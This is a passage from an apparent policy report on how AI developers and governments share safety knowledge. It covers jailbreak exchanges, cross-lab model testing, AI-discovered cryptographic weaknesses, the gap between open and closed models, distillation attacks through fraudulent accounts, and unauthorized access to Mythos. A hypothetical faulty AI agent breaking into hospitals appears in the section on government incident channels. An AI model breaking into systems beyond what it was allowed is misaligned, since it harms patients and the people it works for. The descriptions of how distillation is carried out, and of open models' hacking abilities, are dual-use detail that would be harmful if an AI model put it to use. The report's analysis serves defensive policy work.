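According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols. These mostly belong in the upper part of the table. A company can share all three without sharing its training methods. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* adds that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether or how members enforce it. It suggests that private channels could still help, because a company may be willing to show competitors safety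 research that it would not publish.

Companies that share safety information also have to consider what governments will do with it. A developer may hesitate to tell anyone about its own model's faults after the June 2026 order against Fable 5, which followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) had already called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information responsibly, in a brief published that May.

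#### Testing a competitor's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse. The finding about o3 is more credible because a company has little commercial reason to publish a result that favours its competitor.

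The exercise was meant to find problems that each company's own tests had missed. It revealed few secrets because, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) notes, the models were already publicly available. For the same reason, it could not find problems before the models were released. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would also show a competitor what the developer planned to release.

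#### Competition law

Competition law limits what companies may tell each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is unlikely to violate either, because it need not reveal prices or future products. US authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats would rarely raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such exchanges from antitrust law, but the exemption is temporary and lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025.

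A jailbreak may count as a cyber threat under that act, but a discovery that a model can help someone make a pathogen is harder to classify as one. Sharing such a discovery might also reveal an unreleased product to competitors. The companies' lawyers helped define what members of the Frontier Model Forum may share.

Agreeing to act on a warning is legally riskier than sharing it. If three developers agreed to delay their next models until all of them had a working safeguard, they would be promising not to compete for a while. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because it might lead to unsafe buildings. A short delay tied to a specific danger is easier to defend than a permanent ban on price competition, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it. Governments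 could remove the doubt by ordering the delay or by exempting safety agreements that a regulator has approved from antitrust law.

### What governments tell each other

National safety institutes have shared test methods and results, mostly among friendly countries. In 2024, besides the joint US and British tests, several members of an international network of institutes ran a trial on Llama 3.1 using the Inspect and Moonshot software. The network included Kenya but not China. Because Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, its developer, Meta, did not have to give foreign governments special access.

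American and Chinese researchers cooperate much more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers were the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that in September 2026, after another summit, the United States announced a new AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents.

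Governments could usefully report AI incidents to each other without sharing much technology. Suppose a faulty AI agent belonging to a Chinese company began breaking into American hospitals. Chinese officials could explain that it was an accident and say which accounts the agent was using, so that the Americans could block it, without revealing how the company had trained it. But they might say nothing if they expected sanctions, and the Americans might suspect a deliberate attack. The two governments would also need to agree on which events to report.

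By itself, a channel between two governments gives other countries no warning, even though the same agent could reach hospitals in Kenya. A wider duty to report serious incidents would help countries that have no influence over either government, and it would require less from developers than almost any other duty to share.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Safety knowledge is hardest to share when it also shows how to carry out an attack, as the 2026 cryptography discoveries did. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described how researchers used an AI model to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for proving who sent a message. The discovery made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, and HAWK's developers withdrew it from a US standards competition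 the next day. No working product was affected, so Anthropic could publish the details without endangering users.

OpenAI and Anthropic later found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI about faster than expected progress on the mathematics behind encryption. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

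Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The companies had restricted access to their findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

The warning gave defenders most of what they needed without the dangerous details. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old system. But even a warning gives attackers a clue. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of cryptography. Anyone looking for the hidden weakness could reasonably start with P-256.

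#### When secrecy causes alarm

A separate discovery by Anthropic shows that partial secrecy also causes problems. The discovery concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. On 15 November, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper in a chat group for about 20 cryptographers and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* describes how rumours spread that the company had broken RSA, a much more widely used system. Corporate security teams had to reassure their boards with few facts.

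Anthropic published the research on 30 November with an assessment by outside cryptographers, who found that the attack did not threaten the standards in practice. Some critics blamed the weeks of secrecy for the panic. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) considered the cryptographers' assessment the important part of the story and wished that commentators had waited for the disclosure. A confidential review with an agreed publication date might have satisfied both sides better than an informal message.

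The cryptographers also asked AI developers to share their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort the developers spent on each. This would help engineers choose a strong replacement for a weak system, but it would also save attackers from repeating the failures.

#### Whether to slow the research

The NSA had also asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei reported that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results. It was unclear to VandeHei whether all the companies had complied. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) concluded from the companies' statement that they appeared to be continuing the research.

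Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The evidence supports her on this point, however, since OpenAI and Anthropic separately found the weaknesses they identified within a few months.

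The disagreement depends partly on whether a rival is more likely to steal a discovery or to make it independently. Suppose banks need 18 months to replace a weak system, and a hostile government would discover the weakness on its own in 12 months. If an American developer finds the weakness today and warns the banks, they will be exposed for six months. If the developer first pauses its research for six months, they will be exposed for 12. But if the developer doesn't pause, and spies steal its method three months after it warns the banks, they will be exposed for 15.

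Supporters of a pause can answer that the NSA has already issued its warning, so further work on the same weakness may help attackers more than defenders. Research on the replacements is easier to justify. Three of Anthropic's four papers on lattices increased the company's confidence in one family of replacements, which is useful to know before the internet adopts it.

Other governments have a different reason for concern, because the companies told the US government first. The NSA protects American systems, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and an unpublished weakness could help it do that. There is no public evidence that it used these discoveries this way, but a foreign central bank that relied on the same encryption had to trust the NSA to decide when to warn it. A duty to share safety knowledge could require companies or their governments to alert cybersecurity agencies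 in other countries by a fixed deadline, without disclosing the method of attack. Telling more agencies that a weakness existed would increase the risk of a leak, but banks in those countries could start replacing the old encryption sooner.

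## How long do secrets last?

The companies' case for secrecy and the governments' case for export controls both depend on how long a lead in AI lasts. If rivals can match a new model within months, both measures delay them only briefly, and developers lose little by sharing older models. If the lead lasts for years or keeps growing, a secret is worth much more to its owner, and countries without it fall further behind.

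### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Researchers often measure the lead by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, its researchers found the highest-scoring open-weight model and the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. When they required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the average gap was six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

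Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, instead measures the gap on the day a developer publishes a model's weights. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. The gap was 95 days for its predecessor, Kimi K3, and 175 days for Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon. These figures understate how far open models usually lag, because the gap grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on Raschka's list, but it was 93 days behind.

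Government testers have found larger gaps. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. The institutes used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap grew between July and October.

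A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July, CAISI (2026) and the British institute tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a better success rate, because if each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attacks would be harder, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

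### What the tests miss

Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot include them in the comparison.

The size of the gap between models also depends on the test. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's own results, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of command-line work and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent. On a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 39.4 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 60.9 per cent. A research institute might therefore find the gap serious even if a ministry that wants help with programming might hardly notice it.

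A low score may also be deliberate. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model that anyone can download solved 81 per cent of the problems in one of the company's hacking tests, while an unpublished version without the restrictions solved 90.5 per cent.

### How knowledge gets out

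Companies give away some knowledge by publishing research, and even selling a product shows rivals what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering. Although OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning, DeepSeek published a model of the same kind, R1, four months later. However, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that 11 months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched o1's performance on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

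Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, where many frontier developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Some employees take files too. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

Secrecy gives no protection against independent discovery, such as the weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic found separately.

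#### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. The developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes other versions of the method. A developer can ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, which teaches the weaker model how to reach an answer. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers and use the grades in training.

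Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models, and that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide where requests came from.

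Distillation on this scale could not replace the rest of a model's training. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the 10 trillion or more from which a large model typically learns. The answers would be most useful late in training, when a developer teaches a model skills such as programming and needs good examples more than a lot of text. The developer would still need its own chips, data and engineers.

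In July, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He said Moonshot had also obtained servers with advanced NVIDIA chips and used others in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign companies that steal American models.

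Kratsios did not publish the evidence for his claim. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Kimi K3's training data included Claude's answers, but they could have come from older Claude models or from text that other people posted online.

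The dates also give reason for doubt. Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, because Anthropic had shut it down for much of June. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some highlighted Kimi K3's technical innovations.

Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). China's government has called similar accusations groundless and credits the country's progress to its own research, investment and international cooperation.

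Anthropic has a commercial interest in its accusations and uses them to defend export controls. It argues that Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed, because that progress depends partly on distillation. But the company gave detailed reasons for blaming Moonshot, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The case that Moonshot distilled some Claude models is therefore fairly strong, though the claim that Fable was an important source for Kimi K3 remains unproven.

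Developers have limited legal protection against distillation. They usually complain that it breaks their terms of service rather than infringes copyright, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* explains. Closing accounts helps only for a while. Anthropic found one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum. A developer could stop distillation altogether only by not selling its model to the public.

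#### The unauthorised use of Mythos

Outsiders may gain access to a model even when its developer limits it to selected partners. In April 2026, a small group began using Anthropic's Mythos without authorisation within days of its limited release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online address using information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, which supplies AI training services. Members reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks.

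Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Claude Mythos through a supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). A spokesperson said the incident had not affected Anthropic's own systems (SC Media, *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*). The breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models, according to Tom's Hardware (*How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*).

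These accounts describe people using Mythos, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But the case supports the argument that every additional partner adds a risk, since the group got in through a supplier rather than Anthropic itself.

### Whether the lead will grow

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that before Kimi K3, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Moonshot's next model then had a shorter gap on Raschka's measure. Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's calculation that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open-weight models would soon overtake closed ones, but that seems unlikely, and a short run of good releases can make a trend look stronger than it is.

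One reason to expect a larger gap is that the leading American companies have far more computing power. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, recalls in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100 chips. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicts that open models will not keep up in every area. But limits on chips do not stop Chinese developers entirely. Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model on Huawei chips, without any from NVIDIA, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

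AI itself may increase the lead by speeding up research at the companies that have the best models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In Epoch's figures, a four-month gap equals 8 points, so the frontier was advancing by about 2 points a month. If the leader doubled its pace to 4 points a month while its rival stayed at 2, the gap would grow from 8 points to 32 in a year. The rival would then need another 16 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year.

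The rival would probably speed up too, since it can also use AI for research, including models it buys or downloads. METR studied only one company, so its finding does not show that the leaders are pulling away. But it does mean a gap in months may be a poor measure of how far behind a country is in ability. If progress doubles in speed, a country that stays four months behind is twice as far behind in ability.

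The gap could also grow if companies stop publishing weights. According to @IT, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, and never released those of Behemoth. It has since moved to closed models. Developers in general now wait longer after announcing a model to publish its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons and less for safety checks.

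### What open weights leave out

Open weights are the largest voluntary transfer of AI technology so far, and no treaty requires them. Engineers can adapt some models to local needs in a few hours on a single powerful chip, according to AI Central.

Weights alone do not show what data a model was trained on or how to build its successor. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) compares open weights to a frozen dinner and full openness to a cookbook. A few developers release their data and code as well as the weights. The American non-profit AI2 does this for its OLMo models, which makes them more useful for teaching people to train models.

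Many recipients also lack the computers to run the best models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, far too much for an ordinary computer. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A ministry with a single server is therefore further behind than the usual four-month estimate suggests.

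Licences can also limit the transfer. Metro Libre reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service. This could affect a large regional host that sold access to its neighbours, but it would not affect a ministry that ran the model for its own clinics.

### Releasing a model after a delay

Governments could ask developers to publish each model's weights after a fixed delay, once the model has earned most of its revenue. Falling prices give a rough idea of what the weights would be worth by then. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's finding that the price of output as good as GPT-4's fell by a factor of 50 in three years, from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens. This works out to a factor of about 3.7 a year. The table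 applies that rate to a new model whose output sells for $20 per million tokens at launch.

| Weights released after | Price of similar output by then | What others could probably download already |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $10.40 | A model about as good for general use, and nearly as good at hacking |
| 12 months | $5.40 | Better models, and some of similar quality that run on a home computer |
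| 24 months | $1.50 | Much better models |

After 12 months, the developer could no longer charge $20 even if it kept the weights secret, because customers could buy similar output for $5.40. If it published the weights, it would lose some of its remaining sales and might reveal design features that it still uses. These losses would be much smaller than on the first day, but they would grow if the frontier companies widened their lead over everyone else, because customers would then have fewer alternatives.

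A recipient does not always need the newest model. The research company RedMonk, whose analysis @IT summarises, thinks a model only has to be good enough for practical work, and that open-weight models reached this level by July 2026 at the latest. By that standard, an older model can stay useful for years, except in work such as defending against hackers.

Delay makes some dangerous abilities less dangerous. In the earlier example of a model that finds flaws in hospital software, the software's makers would have fixed the flaws before a release at six months. But many hospitals install updates late or use software that nobody maintains, so some of those flaws would still be open after 24 months.

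The ability to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack stays useful longer, because programmers keep making new mistakes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on Firefox from fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release. An old model with this ability would remain a threat unless software makers delivered fixes sooner after publishing them.

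Help with making a pathogen might be just as dangerous after two years as on the first day, because a software update can't protect people from disease. The danger would fall only if governments had better vaccines or stricter checks on who can buy the necessary materials. A fixed delay is therefore a poor rule for models with strong biological abilities. Governments could instead require a safety test before each release. If a model failed, its developer could withhold it or publish a version trained without the dangerous material. Moonshot's results suggest that removing such material may reduce an ability without eliminating it.

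For most other models, a duty to publish weights after 12 months would give countries little that they could not already download. It would give them more if it also covered the training code and a description of the data, which most open releases leave out. By then, some of the training methods would be out of date and less valuable to competitors, but engineers in a poorer country could still use them to learn how to train a model.
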